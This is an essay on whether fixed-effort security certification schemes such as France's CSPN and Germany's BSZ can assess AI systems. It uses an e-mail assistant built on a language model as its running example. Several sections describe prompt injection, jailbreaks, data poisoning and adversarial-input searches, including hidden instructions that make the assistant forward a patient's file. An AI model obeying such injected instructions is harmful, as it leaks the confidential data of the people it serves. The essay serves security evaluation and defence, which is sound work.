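# Whether fixed-effort security certification can assess learned AI systems

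## How fixed-effort certification works, and what a learned system is

Fixed-effort certification tests the security of IT products. A laboratory attacks the product for an agreed number of working days, and a government agency certifies it if the laboratory found no easy enough way to break it. France started the first such scheme in 2008, Germany followed in 2021, and a European standard has described the general method since 2022. The schemes were developed around network equipment and conventional software, whose behaviour programmers write down as rules. More and more products contain parts whose behaviour comes from training on data, and it is an open question how much the same test can establish about those parts.

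Suppose a company sells an e-mail assistant built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The assistant reads incoming mail, summarises it, drafts replies and sends them once the user agrees. The company submits the assistant for certification in France, and it passes. What does the certificate tell a hospital considering buying it?

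ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, says in a brochure for users that certified functions resist attacks of a set level. The hospital still has to find out which functions and which level. The front page of a certification report lists the functions. In ANSSI (2021), which covers a secure communication product named Secure Xchange Network, that page gives the exact version (3.4.0), the company that applied (SECLAB, of Montpellier), the laboratory that did the testing (AMOSSYS, of Rennes) and the security functions it evaluated, such as the handling of malformed inputs, the storage of secrets and the protection of the configuration. The equivalent page for the e-mail assistant might list user login, encryption of stored mail and separation between customers' mailboxes. It is harder to say whether the page could also list "does not forward confidential mail because a stranger's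 message contains an instruction to do so".

### The parties and the security target

Every certification of this kind involves an applicant, a laboratory and a certification body. *Strengthening Cybersecurity with Fixed Time Cybersecurity Certification of IT-Products*, a December 2022 brochure from the French agency ANSSI and its German counterpart, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), describes the three parties' roles. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, starts the procedure and commissions the laboratory. The laboratory plans and runs the tests, then reports to the certification body with a recommendation. The certification body reviews the report and makes the decision.

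Under the French rules, set out in ANSSI's *Certification de sécurité de premier niveau des produits des technologies de l'information* (2023), the applicant pays for the evaluation, so the laboratory's customer is a company that wants the product to pass. Several provisions counter this conflict of interest. ANSSI accredits each laboratory only for the technical fields in which it judges the staff competent, it can ask to take part in the testing, and it can demand more work if the report seems inadequate. The laboratory may not pass its findings to the applicant until ANSSI has validated them. The applicant may also propose an observer, typically an organisation that wants the evaluation done before it will buy the product, and ANSSI then tells the observer when the evaluation starts and what the results are. Our hospital could ask to be an observer. Otherwise, it depends partly on the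 applicant's goodwill, because the applicant decides whether ANSSI publishes the certification report.

The applicant also supplies the security target, the document that states what the product protects, against whom, and by which functions. The laboratory tests the product against this document, which is short (roughly ten pages, according to ANSSI and BSI) but determines most of what a certificate means. The target has to identify the product and version, describe who will use it and in what surroundings, and name the sensitive assets, the attackers and the threats. It then sorts the product's functions into those that the laboratory will evaluate, those that are active but outside the evaluation, and those that are switched off or out of an attacker's reach. The laboratory won't check whether functions in the second group work properly, but it does treat them as possible ways in. The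 sensitive assets must always include the system on which the product runs, so a program with flawless encryption still fails if it lets an attacker take over the computer underneath.

The target also lists third-party components with their versions, and the applicant may cut the detailed list from the public copy. A language model from another supplier would presumably belong on that list, so the hospital might not find out which model it is buying.

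An applicant who writes the target has some freedom to write an easy one. ANSSI refuses targets that it considers misleading. Its examples are a target for a public cash machine that ignores physical attacks and a target for a firewall that covers only the login for changing its settings. A target for an e-mail assistant that covered the login page but left out everything the language model does would closely resemble the firewall example. ANSSI also accepts only certain kinds of security function for evaluation, which matters a good deal for learned systems.

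Most e-mail assistants run on someone else's computers, so certifying them involves further assumptions. The French method originally assumed that the people who benefit from a product's security also control the machines it runs on. ANSSI's *Méthodologie d'évaluation CSPN pour les logiciels déployés sur des infrastructures de cloud* (2024) extends the method to software that customers use as an online service. Its running example is a secure messaging product, in which the user's sensitive assets are the messages. Only the software is evaluated. If the product relies on a rented platform or rented machines, the security target lists that service as trustworthy, and the evaluator does not question this. ANSSI may add a reminder to the certification report that the certificate is meaningful only to people who trust the service.

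ANSSI wrote these rules with servers and platforms in mind, and it is unclear where a rented language model falls under them. For products that depend on a third party's online service, ANSSI suggests in its general procedure that the developer let users switch the dependency off. Switching off the language model in an e-mail assistant would leave only an ordinary e-mail program.

### A CSPN evaluation, step by step

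The French scheme is the *Certification de sécurité de premier niveau*, or CSPN, which ANSSI translates as "First Level Security Certification" in its 2020 English version of the criteria. A standard evaluation takes 25 person-days of work within eight calendar weeks. The laboratory gets another 10 person-days, for a total of 35, if essential security functions rely on cryptography, as they would for an assistant that stores encrypted mail. ANSSI or the laboratory can propose a different figure, but the laboratory has to justify its proposal, for instance by citing a difficult installation, a large number of security functions, proprietary protocols or access to the source code. The total must be between 15 and 60 person-days.

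Two rules keep the work inside that budget. First, the applicant cannot update the product during the evaluation, even to fix a flaw, and can change the accompanying documents only if ANSSI agrees. Second, the laboratory works in what ANSSI calls *mode tunnel*, with no contact from the applicant unless the laboratory asks for it, so the applicant should not learn of the evaluators' progress.

ANSSI's *Critères pour l'évaluation en vue d'une certification de sécurité de premier niveau* (2024) divides the evaluation into five phases. The phases can overlap, but the fifth uses the findings from all of the first four.

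Phase 1 is a desk check. The evaluator confirms that the security target and the description of the cryptography have the required form, and looks for contradictions between them.

In phase 2 the evaluator follows the manual to install the product in its recommended configuration, on a test platform that resembles normal use, to check whether an ordinary installation ends in a secure state. Building the platform does not count towards the evaluation. For online software, the evaluator normally installs a private copy at the laboratory while the developer watches and points out mistakes, which go into the report as evidence that the manual is easy to misread. If a private copy is impossible, the laboratory may test the hosted version, but only with unlimited access and the host's permission to run any kind of test. A company that rents its language model from a large AI developer could have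 trouble obtaining either.

Phase 3 covers the documentation. If parts are missing, the evaluator judges whether users could still run the product as the target describes, given the skills they are likely to have. The evaluator can also interview the developers, if they are willing. ANSSI recommends interviewing them early and going back with further questions as they come up.

In Phase 4, the evaluator checks whether each security function works as described in the target. The evaluator first writes a test plan that covers every listed function and every cryptographic mechanism. The plan includes any acceptance criteria and explains the choice of methods and tools. If the product uses a new technology, ANSSI may want to approve the plan before the evaluator runs the tests. The evaluator can supplement the tests by reading configuration files, or source code if it is available.

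In phase 5, the evaluator attacks the product. The evaluator first maps the attack surface, which is every point where an outsider could interact with the product, including insecure set-ups that a reasonable administrator might choose by accident. The evaluator then lists the known vulnerabilities of this product, along with any found in similar products that haven't been ruled out for this one. The evaluator uses this information to plan a strategy that must support a verdict on the whole attack surface in the time available, with easy attacks tried before elaborate ones. The strategy changes as results arrive. If the parts of the product turn out to be well isolated from each other, several planned attacks become lower priorities, whereas a small foothold in an unimportant process may be worth pursuing instead of something else. ANSSI and BSI describe the whole exercise as the simulation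 of an attacker with predefined skills and resources.

An attack counts as complete only if it compromises one of the assets in the security target. The evaluator rates the attack's difficulty by its attack potential, which is the sum of points for time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment. The product fails if any complete attack scores low enough. ANSSI also allows a negative verdict without a successful attack when the evaluator cannot be sure of having the full list of known vulnerabilities for the product and its third-party components, or when that list is too long to work through in the time. This rule is sensible for a test with a deadline, since a product could otherwise pass by being too messy to examine. Finally, the evaluator judges whether the product weakens the system it runs on.

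The laboratory's report then goes to ANSSI, which checks it and hears a presentation of the results. If the product does not meet its security target and no realistic measure in its operating environment would compensate, the procedure stops and ANSSI notifies the applicant. Otherwise ANSSI writes the certification report, and its director general signs it on behalf of the prime minister. The certificate applies to one version, expires after three years, and can be suspended if someone finds a vulnerability.

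According to ANSSI, a pass establishes that the product provides the functions in its security target, and that the laboratory could not exploit any vulnerability within reach of an attacker of "enhanced-basic" level during the evaluation. ANSSI adds that nobody can guarantee the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities. Thales, the French defence and electronics group, describes CSPN on a company page as a test of resistance to moderate-level attacks, which overstates ANSSI's criterion. Under that criterion, an attack that takes a moderate-level attacker does not count as a defeat, so a certified product may well be vulnerable to one. For the hospital, a pass means that some competent people spent about seven person-weeks on this version of the assistant, tried the easiest attacks first, and did not reach any of the listed assets with easy attacks.

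### How the schemes came about

CSPN was created to make certification faster and cheaper. In 2005 the French prime minister commissioned a report from the member of parliament Pierre Lasbordes. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *First-level safety certificate for software quality* traces the scheme to the third of the report's six recommendations, which called for more certified products and for "reducing certification times and costs". The effort is fixed for each product, but the amount considered sufficient has risen over time. The experimental phase opened in April 2008 with a load of 20 person-days, which ANSSI raised to 25 when it ended the experiment in 2011. ANSSI made the load adjustable in 2018 and moved the ceiling to 60 in January 2023.

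Germany's version is the *Beschleunigte Sicherheitszertifizierung* ("accelerated security certification"), or BSZ, which BSI designed to be compatible with CSPN. BSI has recognised laboratories for it since 1 October 2021, according to BSI's *Scope Accelerated Security Certification (BSZ)*. In June 2022 the two agencies agreed to recognise each other's certificates, with some exceptions, for an initial two years. The agreement continued beyond that term. A shared logo for recognised certificates came into use in August 2024, and ICCC's *BSI Scheme for Fixed-Time Certification* (2026), which announces a BSI talk for 30 September 2026, describes the two agencies as still harmonising the schemes under the agreement.

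BSZ is the narrower of the two schemes. BSI's *Beschleunigte Sicherheitszertifizierung (BSZ)* lists the eligible products as general network components, embedded networked devices, a high-speed connector in the telematics infrastructure, and certain components that work with smart-meter gateways. An e-mail assistant is none of these, so its maker would have to apply in France and hope that Germany recognised the result.

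By then Spain and the Netherlands had fixed-effort schemes too (LINCE and BSPA), and certificates from different countries were hard to compare. The European standards bodies responded with EN 17640, which CEN-CENELEC's *New EN 17640 'Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products'* (2022) announced in October. The standard sets out evaluation tasks, from a completeness check to penetration testing, which an agency can combine into an evaluation at any of the three assurance levels in the EU's Cybersecurity Act (basic, substantial and high). iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* lists among its contents the skill levels and estimated units of work for planning each task in advance. BSZ implements the standard, and ANSSI says CSPN meets its requirements for the high level.

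An amended edition of EN 17640 appeared in 2026, and the Estonian version, EVS's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2026), has been valid since 15 July. According to its summary, the method also suits self-assessment where appropriate, so a manufacturer could in principle follow the standard without an outside laboratory or an agency. A reference to the standard alone is therefore less informative than a CSPN or BSZ certificate.

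All three differ from the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), the older international scheme for evaluating IT security. That scheme is still active, and its companion volume on evaluation method, ISO/IEC's *Sécurité de l'information, cybersécurité et protection de la vie privée* (2026), reached a fourth edition in May. The most visible difference is that a Common Criteria evaluation has no fixed time limit. The larger difference is that the laboratory spends the evaluation working through documentation of the product's design and development, which applicants supply in more detail the higher the assurance they seek. Under its Common Criteria procedure for sites, ANSSI also certifies sites separately from any product.

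CSPN requires almost none of this. The only design document it requires is the description of the cryptography, and documents on version management or office security are optional. ANSSI explains the choice by citing EN 17640, under which evaluators should keep the analysis of development documents to a minimum because it takes so much time, and can replace it with, for example, penetration tests. ANSSI also treats CSPN and Common Criteria as alternatives, and normally refuses a CSPN application if a similar version of the product already has an internationally recognised Common Criteria certificate or is in the process of getting one.

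Studying a product's design gives an evaluator grounds for confidence that do not depend on which attacks the laboratory tried. A CSPN certificate depends much more on those attacks. The choice between studying the design and relying on attacks is less clear-cut for a learned system, because even complete design documents would leave out most of what the system does.

### Learned components

A programmer might write a rule into an ordinary mail program such as "if the sender's domain is not on the approved list, show a warning". An evaluator can find that line, read it, and test it with domains that are on the list and domains that are not. A learned component has no such line for its behaviour because of how developers produce it.

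A learned component is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Write it as $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together. Training means searching for values of $\theta$ that make the function do well on a collection of examples. For $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a desired output $y_i$, the developer picks a measure of error $\ell$ and tries to make the average error small:

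$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The search starts from random parameter values. A program computes how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. Each step is $\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where the small number $\eta$ sets the step size. In practice, each step uses only a small batch of the examples. The developers choose the shape of the function, the data and the measure of error, but the search sets the parameter values, and the developers usually couldn't say what any particular parameter is for.

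In a language model, $x$ is a stretch of text and $y$ is the word or word fragment that comes next. Large models have billions of parameters, and some have more than a trillion. After this first training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers, and the model learns to follow instructions and decline some requests. To produce a reply, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment. The program running the model then picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The program usually picks partly at random, so the same e-mail can yield two different summaries.

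The code that runs such a model is short compared with what the model can do, and nearly all of it is multiplication and addition. It performs the same kinds of operation whether the assistant is summarising a newsletter or leaking a patient's file. If the assistant declines to send the payroll to a stranger, it isn't following a specific instruction in the code to decline. The refusal results from all the parameters acting together on the exact text of the request, and a differently worded request might not be refused. Researchers can trace some behaviours to particular groups of parameters, but nobody can yet inspect a large model and determine what it will do with an input that no one has tried. An evaluator who used the option of source-code review in phase 4 could therefore confirm that the arithmetic is correct, but not determine how the assistant would respond to untried inputs.

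Much of the assistant is ordinary code rather than a learned system. This includes the login, the encrypted storage and the function that sends messages, and a CSPN laboratory can test these as it tests any other product. Assessment becomes difficult where the learned component determines what the ordinary code does. In France, ANSSI published security recommendations for generative AI in April 2024, and Campus Cyber's *Guide d'implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2026) helps administrators and users to apply them. However, the guide does not cover agentic systems, which act as well as write, and an assistant that sends mail is a simple agentic system.

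### Attacks on learned components

An adversarial input is one deliberately created or altered to make a learned component err, such as a fraudulent e-mail reworded until the filter classifies it as harmless. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into material that a language model will process, such as a message or an attachment, and the model acts on them as though they came from its user. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Data poisoning means planting examples in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves, perhaps only when a certain phrase appears. Red-teaming, which phase 5 of a CSPN evaluation does under a deadline, means having people or programs try to make a system fail as an adversary would.

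Prompt injection is the obvious worry for the e-mail assistant. The model receives the vendor's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's e-mail as one run of text. It gives some parts more weight than others, but that too is a learned behaviour. ANSSI's rules for online software require the security target to cover attacks by outsiders, and the function they require against them is identification and authentication. This works against someone trying to log in, but an attacker using prompt injection never logs in and needs only the hospital's e-mail address.

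People who accept all of this still disagree about what kind of testing should follow. Some would certify within a budget. They argue that a fixed-effort test against a clear security target gives buyers affordable, comparable evidence about a learned system, much as it does about a firewall, provided that nobody mistakes the certificate for a guarantee. Others would continue bug bounties, public competitions and automated attacks for as long as the system is in use, because attackers adapt and find new failures as they put in more effort. A third group would rely on proofs and containment. They argue that no number of failed attacks can justify trust in a learned component, so builders should prove what they can about it and limit the damage it can do when it goes wrong.

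## The case for certifying AI systems within a fixed budget

Without an independent test, a hospital choosing an e-mail assistant has little to rely on beyond the vendor's word. Supporters of certification within a fixed budget can make this argument while accepting that a language model has undiscovered failures, that attackers will find some of them, and that a laboratory with a few weeks may find none. Most of the case for testing AI this way rests on rules that ANSSI wrote for conventional products, but ANSSI's *Rapport d'activité 2025* describes dedicated certification schemes for AI as necessary and their evaluation methods as work in progress.

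### What a pass claims

ANSSI holds that no amount of testing can show any product it certifies to be safe, so this common objection to certifying language models is not specific to them. In the CSPN criteria, it states that exploitable vulnerabilities may remain and asks readers to treat even a clean result with the caution that IT security always calls for.

On ANSSI's points scale for attack potential, a product fails if a successful attack on it scores 13 or fewer. Suppose an evaluator needs four days to write an e-mail that makes a hospital's AI assistant forward a patient's file, and the security target lists patient files as an asset. In ANSSI's default table, up to a week of work scores 1 point, and a competent attacker who is not an expert scores 3. The attack scores 0 on the other factors because it needs no inside knowledge, special equipment or access beyond the hospital's e-mail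 address. The total is 4, so the assistant fails.

This threshold makes it possible to refute a pass. If a researcher published a four-point attack on the certified version a month later, everyone could see that the laboratory had missed something it was supposed to look for, and ANSSI could suspend the certificate. A vendor's assurance that its model is "robust" is harder to refute because it is less definite. But the caveat helps buyers only if they know about it, and a purchasing department is more likely to see the certificate than the criteria.

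### A search that follows its findings

Some tests of language models consist of a fixed list of prompts, and a developer can train a model to handle the list. Phase 5 of a CSPN evaluation is closer to what researchers call an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs for the defence under test and revises as results come in. If an instruction hidden in a message made the assistant draft an unwanted reply but not send it, the evaluator could drop other work and look for a way to get the reply sent.

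ANSSI lets evaluators look for vulnerabilities in any part of the product, by any means available to them. For any assistant built on a language model, their list of known vulnerabilities would normally include prompt injection. They also must not ignore attacks that start from a false sense of security among users. Our assistant asks the user to approve each reply. If a stranger's message can distort the summary the user relies on, that approval protects less than it seems to, and an evaluator would have grounds to investigate.

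Certifying AI systems within a fixed budget requires evaluators who know how to attack language models. ANSSI recently extended certification to another new technology, post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. It updated its policy for accrediting laboratories in March 2025, accredited the first laboratory for the new field on 29 September, and issued the first two certificates in October. The CSPN criteria also allow scoring tables specific to one kind of product. Smart cards already have their own, and ANSSI could write one for AI.

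Cryptography is an easier case, however, because an evaluator can compare an encryption function's output with that of a reference implementation. No reference implementation exists for summarizing an e-mail fairly or deciding when to refuse a request.

### The ordinary software around the model

AI systems have the vulnerabilities of other IT systems as well as some of their own, and conventional software may make up most of an AI product's code. ANSSI's *L'IA au service de la détection* presents a market study of 18 vendors, including Microsoft, Darktrace and HarfangLab, whose products detect cyberattacks or help people respond to them. Sixteen of the vendors build their own predictive models for tasks such as spotting unusual network traffic. For generative features, they mostly use language models from large developers, and so far they prefer to call models that run on the supplier's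 servers. The vendors adapt these models without retraining them, using carefully written prompts and retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input.

So the code such a vendor writes for a generative feature is largely conventional. It handles retrieval, access controls, the connection to the model and the checks on its output. Penetration testers have long experience of breaking code like this. usd's *A5* (2026), a news page from a German security consultancy, mentions a test in which the firm's own testers found hard-coded credentials and two cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in another user's browser, the latter in the Teamcenter web application. One test can't show how often such flaws occur, but an AI product could have either kind, and an attacker who finds a password in the code doesn't need to trick the model.

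The share of a system that is ordinary code is a poor guide to how much of its risk lies in that code. The function that sends messages may be flawless and still send whatever the model writes. A laboratory can partly address this by testing whether the ordinary code enforces a limit regardless of what the model produces, such as "No message leaves without the user's approval." Programmers write such a limit as an explicit rule, and skilled evaluators can do much of the work of checking it in a few weeks.

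### Cost, deadlines and comparison

When the workload is known in advance, a laboratory can quote a price for the test and a vendor can decide whether it can afford it. This matters more for AI than for firewalls because independent assessments of AI are scarce. According to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA*, outsiders generally have to rely on the model suppliers' own opinions about the gravest risks, such as offensive hacking or help with biological weapons. A CSPN laboratory would not settle those questions either. But independent assessments are also scarce for a buyer with a more modest concern, such as leaked e-mail, and for that buyer a limited independent test is clearly better than none.

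The deadline also constrains the vendor. With no fixed end and no ban on updates, a vendor could patch each failure as the evaluators found it until the product passed, and the buyer would see only the pass. That would be especially misleading for a learned component, because a vendor can train a model to refuse particular attacks without making it resist variations on them.

Comparability is the weakest of the claimed benefits. CSPN laboratories use common scoring tables and follow a report structure that ANSSI prescribes, but the workload varies between products and each applicant writes its own security target. A protection profile, a standard security target for a class of products, would let laboratories evaluate rival assistants against the same requirements. EN 17640 allows for evaluating such profiles, but ANSSI has not adopted that option. Applicants may draw on generic targets,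 but laboratories do not check whether they have followed them. A hospital choosing between two certified assistants would therefore have to compare their security targets, and might find that only one covers the language model.

### Composition

When a product contains a model that another company trained, the laboratory has to decide how much of the model to test again. The 2026 amendment to EN 17640 offers a procedure for this, called composition. Under the October 2025 draft, a composite product has at least two components, including a base component that an evaluator has already assessed and another that relies on it. EVS has since adopted the final version, and its wording may differ from the draft.

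The base component comes with two documents:

- Developer guidelines explain how to integrate the component so that its security functions are active, what surroundings it assumes, how to use its interfaces safely, and what the integrator must do to keep its resistance at the stated attack potential.
- An evaluation report for composition gives the assurance level and describes the earlier tests, including their purpose, depth and results. Where relevant, it also lists what an evaluator can test only in the finished product, and why.

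The evaluator of the finished product checks these documents, decides how far the earlier results still apply, and tests the security functions that depend on the base component. Evaluators can repeat the procedure as a product gains further components.

Suppose the supplier of the e-mail assistant's language model had it evaluated this way. The guidelines might require the assistant's maker to mark which text comes from outsiders. The evaluators might report that they spent a certain number of days trying to make the model obey instructions in marked text, and that they had not tested what happens when the model can send mail. The laboratory testing the assistant could then spend its time on the sending function. Ten vendors using the same model would not each have to pay a laboratory to repeat the first weeks of work. The hospital would also benefit, because the draft adds guidance on naming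 the base component and its certificate in the security target.

How much work composition would save depends on how well the model's test results carry over to the product. An encryption library does the same calculation whichever product calls it, but a language model's behaviour depends on the surrounding text. A model that ignored hidden instructions in the first laboratory may follow them inside the assistant, so evaluators could have to repeat many of the tests.

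Another practical obstacle is that a supplier must first obtain an evaluation of its model that a certification scheme accepts. A supplier's own red-teaming report would probably not qualify, because the draft's definition of composition excludes other ways of gaining confidence in third-party components. The draft also leaves each scheme to set its own conditions for accepting a component's certificate, and warns that composition does not suit every product. ANSSI's current criteria, written to match the 2022 edition of the standard, contain no composition task. A feasibility study by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, included composition among the prerequisites for certifying AI, along with evaluation standards specific to machine learning.

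### What Article 42 of the AI Act presumes

Certification also has a legal use. The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, those whose intended use could seriously affect people's safety or rights. An ordinary e-mail assistant is probably not high-risk, but one that ranked patients' messages by medical urgency might be. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and a certificate can help with the cybersecurity requirement.

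Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 42*, with the amendments in force on 27 July 2026, requires authorities to presume that a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it holds a certificate or statement of conformity under a European cybersecurity scheme. The scheme's references must appear in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption applies only "in so far as" the certificate covers the cybersecurity requirements. If the security target left out the language model, the vendor would have to show by other means that the model meets them. According to the recital behind the provision, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a certified system must still meet the separate requirements for accuracy and robustness.

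A CSPN or BSZ certificate does not trigger the presumption, because both schemes are national. As of January 2026, the EU had formally adopted only one European scheme, according to Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification*. This is EUCC, which ENISA describes as the European scheme on Common Criteria. The European Commission lists intrusion detection systems and detection and response platforms among the products EUCC covers, so the vendor of a security product with a learned component could apply. However, ENISA concluded that EUCC would need new components and protection profiles to cover controls specific to AI. For now, the only European certificate that could trigger the presumption is based on Common Criteria, the slower and more heavily documented approach to which CSPN was meant to offer an alternative.

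CEN-CENELEC describes EN 17640 as the first standard designed to implement the requirements of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, so a future European scheme could build on it to adopt fixed-effort testing. Progress on European schemes has been slow, though. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026) notes that the cloud scheme, the closest fit for a hosted assistant, still lacked a final draft when the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act on 20 January 2026.

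A new third paragraph of Article 42 opens a different route for high-risk systems that fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Such a system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it fulfils the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act. Boero (2026) reports in *L'ANSSI dévoile comment la France va certifier la cybersécurité de vos appareils* that the Cyber Resilience Act will apply from 11 December 2027 and that ANSSI has published its rules for notifying the bodies that will assess products. The law as adopted (European Union, 2024) provides separately for certain critical products that must obtain a European certificate. Makers of other products may be able to use the new route without a certificate, which weakens the legal incentive to seek one.

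### What France and Germany offer for AI today

Several French and German bodies already publish criteria for AI or issue certificates, but most of them examine how an organisation works. LNE, the French national metrology and testing laboratory, offers a *Certification de processus pour l'intelligence artificielle* that covers the design, development, evaluation and maintenance of any function based on machine learning. Auditors study the applicant's documents, visit for an initial audit, and return after 12 and 24 months. The certificate comes up for renewal after three years. The yearly visits suit a technology that changes often, but the certificate attests that a company follows good practice, not that anyone has tried to break its product.

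Germany's newest effort, the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5), is also an audit. BSI published a draft in July 2026 and took comments until 31 August. usd describes A5 as a set of criteria with an audit method. The first criteria form a basic module that applies to any technology or use. The method follows both BSI's existing C5 approach and the international auditing standard ISAE 3000. In such an audit, an auditor gathers evidence that an organisation has the controls it claims and that they work. usd argues that traditional IT security approaches alone are no longer enough for AI. It stands to gain from a new framework because it advises companies on AI governance, but ANSSI has reached much the same conclusion.

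BSI warns in its earlier *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* (AIC4) that the existence of an audit report does not show that a service is robust enough for a particular use. Customers have to judge that themselves from the report. BSI has since added catalogues for two sectors, which usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* identifies as finance and public administration.

The French project SEPIA (*Sécurité des produits IA*) comes closest to extending CSPN-style attacks to AI. ANSSI has led it since 2025, with the public research institute INRIA, LNE, the evaluation laboratories and the defence ministry's AI agency. According to LeMagIT, the partners are cataloguing known attacks on AI systems and defences against them, and will develop evaluations and penetration tests for outside auditors to carry out. The project covers both AI systems and security products that use AI, and ANSSI lists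 certifying such security products among its main lines of work.

A security product that uses AI could in principle already obtain an ordinary CSPN certificate, because the applicant can list the learned function as active but outside the evaluation. The certificate would then not cover how well that function resists attack. Certifying the function itself requires an agreed method, and ANSSI was still checking its own in August 2026. La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reports that the agency invited bids that month for a second opinion on SEPIA's approach to future evaluations.

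## The case for open-ended adversarial search

A laboratory that attacks a product for 25 person-days and then stops is betting that the easy attacks will turn up early. Supporters of open-ended search think this is a poor bet for a learned component, and they would keep attacking the system for as long as anyone uses it. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A learned component accepts far more inputs than anyone can test, and nobody knows how to sort them into groups that will behave alike.
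2. Its failures lie scattered among those inputs and do not come from one faulty routine.
3. Correcting one failure often leaves similar ones in place.
4. An attack that works on one model often works on others.
5. Attackers keep looking for as long as the system is worth attacking.
6. Defenders should therefore keep looking for as long as attackers do.

The first five points are empirical, and any of them could be false for a particular system. The last is a recommendation, which also assumes that defenders gain enough from each failure they find to justify the effort of looking for it.

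### How learned failures differ from coded bugs

The approved-list rule in an ordinary mail program sorts an enormous number of possible addresses into two groups. An evaluator can test a few addresses from each group, add some awkward ones, and be fairly confident about the rest. If the rule wrongly accepts addresses in capital letters, it accepts them all for the same reason, and correcting one line of code fixes the error for all of them.

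Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), who all worked for BSI, explain in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* why this approach fails for trained systems. Their smallest example is LeNet-5, a 1998 network that recognizes handwritten digits. Its input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels with 8 bits per pixel, or 6,272 bits, so there are $2^{6272}$ possible images. A machine that had tested a billion of them every second since the beginning of the universe would have tested about $2^{88}$. For BERT, an early language model that accepts up to 512 word fragments at a time, far fewer than current assistants, they put the number of possible inputs at up to $2^{7680}$.

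An ordinary mail program also accepts an astronomical number of messages, so these numbers alone don't set a learned component apart. They matter for a learned component because it has no readable rule that sorts the inputs into groups. An evaluator who has tried one fraudulent e-mail therefore doesn't know which other e-mails the result applies to. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that a test's result depends on which techniques the evaluator happens to use, because sampling cannot efficiently cover the input space.

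Training examples cover only a tiny part of what a system could receive, because they come from the kind of data people expect it to receive. The model learns from them an approximate boundary, say between harmless and fraudulent mail, and it errs wherever that boundary differs from the correct one. According to Berghoff and colleagues, an attacker on a realistic system can almost always find an input that causes such an error close to any starting input. These errors rarely occur by chance, so months of normal use may not reveal them.

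An attacker can look for them on purpose, though. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the error $\ell$ small. The attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and looks for a change $\delta$ to the input that makes the error large, while keeping the change below some limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

For images, an attacker who has the model's parameters can search for inputs that cause errors, using the same kind of calculation that training uses to reduce errors. Text is harder to search because words don't change by small amounts, but the aim is the same.

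*Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023) presents an audit that illustrates the gap between a classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs and on inputs chosen to fool it. The classifier identified German traffic signs with a standard accuracy above 99%, and the auditors required at least 90% under worse conditions. Of 2,580 images, it classified 2,031 (79%) correctly in heavy rain and 552 (21%) under a standard automated attack. It passed a separate check that its decisions depended on the signs' figures, colours or shapes, so a classifier can rely on the relevant features and still be easy to fool.

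This is good evidence that failures surround ordinary inputs, but any competent laboratory with a deadline would have found the same problem, so it does not show that a search has to go on indefinitely. The length of the search matters more when the developer has already trained the system against the standard attacks.

### What a repair covers

Suppose an evaluator finds a message that makes our hospital's e-mail assistant forward a patient's file. The developer can train the model on that message until it refuses to forward the file. The training changes parameters that also affect how the model handles every other input, so the developer can't tell by inspecting them what the repair covers. It may work on thousands of similar messages or only on near copies, and it may break something that used to work. Programmers write incomplete fixes too, but they can read the corrected code to see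 which cases it handles.

Researchers can't predict how far a repair will carry over to other attacks, so they have to test it, and the results up to 2020 were poor. Berghoff and colleagues knew of no general defence that reliably withstood adaptive attacks. Because some defences worked only while attackers didn't know how they operated, Berghoff and colleagues want evaluators to assume that attackers do know. The best-known remedy, adversarial training, adds attacks to the training data. It can make a model more robust against the kinds of attack its developers anticipated, and in some experiments it held up comparatively well against strong attacks. A repair may therefore protect against much more than the example that prompted it.

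Attacks also carry over from one model to another, which researchers call transferability. An attacker with no access to a model's internals can often develop an attack on a similar model, even one of a different type, and then use it on the target. One explanation is that models trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns. Coded products also share vulnerabilities, but usually because they contain the same code, which a list of components would show. For learned components, transferability means that an attacker can practise for months without sending the target any messages. It also weakens the defence of running several models and taking a majority vote.

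However, transferability helps evaluators with a deadline. ANSSI's method already requires them to list vulnerabilities found in similar products. If attacks on other language models tend to work on the assistant's model too, a laboratory can save time by starting from that list.

The less a repair carries over to similar attacks, the more failures remain, but the less defenders gain from finding another one. If each repair covered only the message that prompted it, people could attack the assistant forever without making it noticeably safer. Open-ended search is worthwhile if repairs carry over at least partly, or if a finding leads to some change other than retraining, such as removing the assistant's ability to send attachments.

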